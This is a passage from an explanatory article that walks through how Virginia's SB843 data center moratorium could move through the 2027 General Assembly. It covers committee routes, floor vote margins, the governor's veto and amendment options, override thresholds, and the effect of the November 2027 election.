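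Some defeats were temporary. In 2025 Governor Youngkin vetoed a site-assessment bill much like HB153 and a Roem bill to study how to reduce demand at busy times. In 2026 Spanberger signed HB153, and the legislature sent her Roem's study bill again, according to Cardinal News' *Bills on data center siting and water usage remain unresolved* (2026). HB153 became law because the governor had changed, but Perry can't count on another change soon, because Spanberger's term lasts until January 2030.

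### The steps ahead

The 2027 session opens on January 13. Virginia's constitution limits sessions in odd-numbered years to 30 days unless two thirds of each chamber's members agree to extend them. Legislators normally extend them to 46 days, which would end this session on February 27.

SB843 must first pass at least one Senate committee. It could go to Local Government, which approved SB94 by 8–5 with one abstention, because of its zoning provisions, or to Commerce and Labor because of its power provisions. If it then went to Finance and Appropriations, as SB94 did, Lucas would be well placed to help it. These early hearings would also be the easiest time to amend the bill to exempt approved projects or shorten the three-year moratorium.

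On the Senate floor, the bill needs a majority of those voting. If everyone voted and every Republican opposed it, Perry could lose one Democrat and still win, because Lieutenant Governor Ghazala Hashmi, also a Democrat, could break the 20–20 tie. If Perry lost two Democrats, the bill would fail unless a Republican voted for it, so support from Sturtevant or Stuart could decide the vote.

The Senate would have to pass the bill by about February 9, the usual deadline for each chamber to finish its own bills. A House committee would then hear it. On the House floor, the bill could lose 13 Democrats and still pass with 51 votes. Getting a floor vote would be harder, because the speaker could send SB843 to the Rules Committee, where HB1515 stopped.

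If the House changed the bill, the Senate would have to accept the changes or negotiate a compromise. Both chambers would then vote on the same text.

Spanberger could sign that text, veto it, send it back with amendments, or do nothing and let it become law. If the bill reached her at the end of a session closing on February 27, she would have until March 29 to act. Legislators would return on April 7 to vote on her vetoes and amendments.

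With full attendance, overriding a veto would take 67 delegates and 27 senators, so a united Democratic Party would still need three Republicans in the House and six in the Senate. The final SB94 vote would have met both thresholds, but a vote on a moratorium almost certainly wouldn't, especially since some Democrats would hesitate to override their own governor.

Spanberger could avoid a veto by proposing amendments. For example, she could propose replacing the three-year moratorium with a shorter pause that ended when her new rules took effect. Each chamber could accept the change by a simple majority. If either refused, she could still veto the original bill, and legislators could not override that veto because their April meeting would be over.

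In that case a final decision could come as late as May 7, less than eight weeks before the moratorium would begin. Developers couldn't safely wait that long to find out whether they needed their approvals by June 30, so even a bill that failed could cause a rush for approvals in the spring.

Congress is unlikely to settle the matter before the General Assembly does. *Virginia's federal lawmakers lock in on regulating data centers* (Heckt, 2026) reports that U.S. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, both Virginia Democrats, have introduced data center bills in Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, ten days before the Virginia session opens.

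### The November 2027 election

All 140 General Assembly seats are on the ballot on November 2, 2027. Senators serve four-year terms and last faced voters in 2023, when data centers were a much smaller issue in most of the state.

This gives members from Loudoun and Prince William a reason to vote for a pause even if they expect a veto. Scott and Surovell have to consider the whole caucus, including Democrats who rely on support from construction unions. They could protect both groups by letting the Senate pass SB843 and then stopping it in a House committee, where only a few delegates would have to vote against it.

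If SB843 became law, the moratorium would have been in effect for four months on election day. That is too soon for voters to see much effect on their electric bills or property taxes, though builders might already have stopped work if the law blocked grid connections. The new legislature would meet in January 2028, with two and a half years of the moratorium left. It could repeal the moratorium or add the statewide plan that the bill, as reported, doesn't require.
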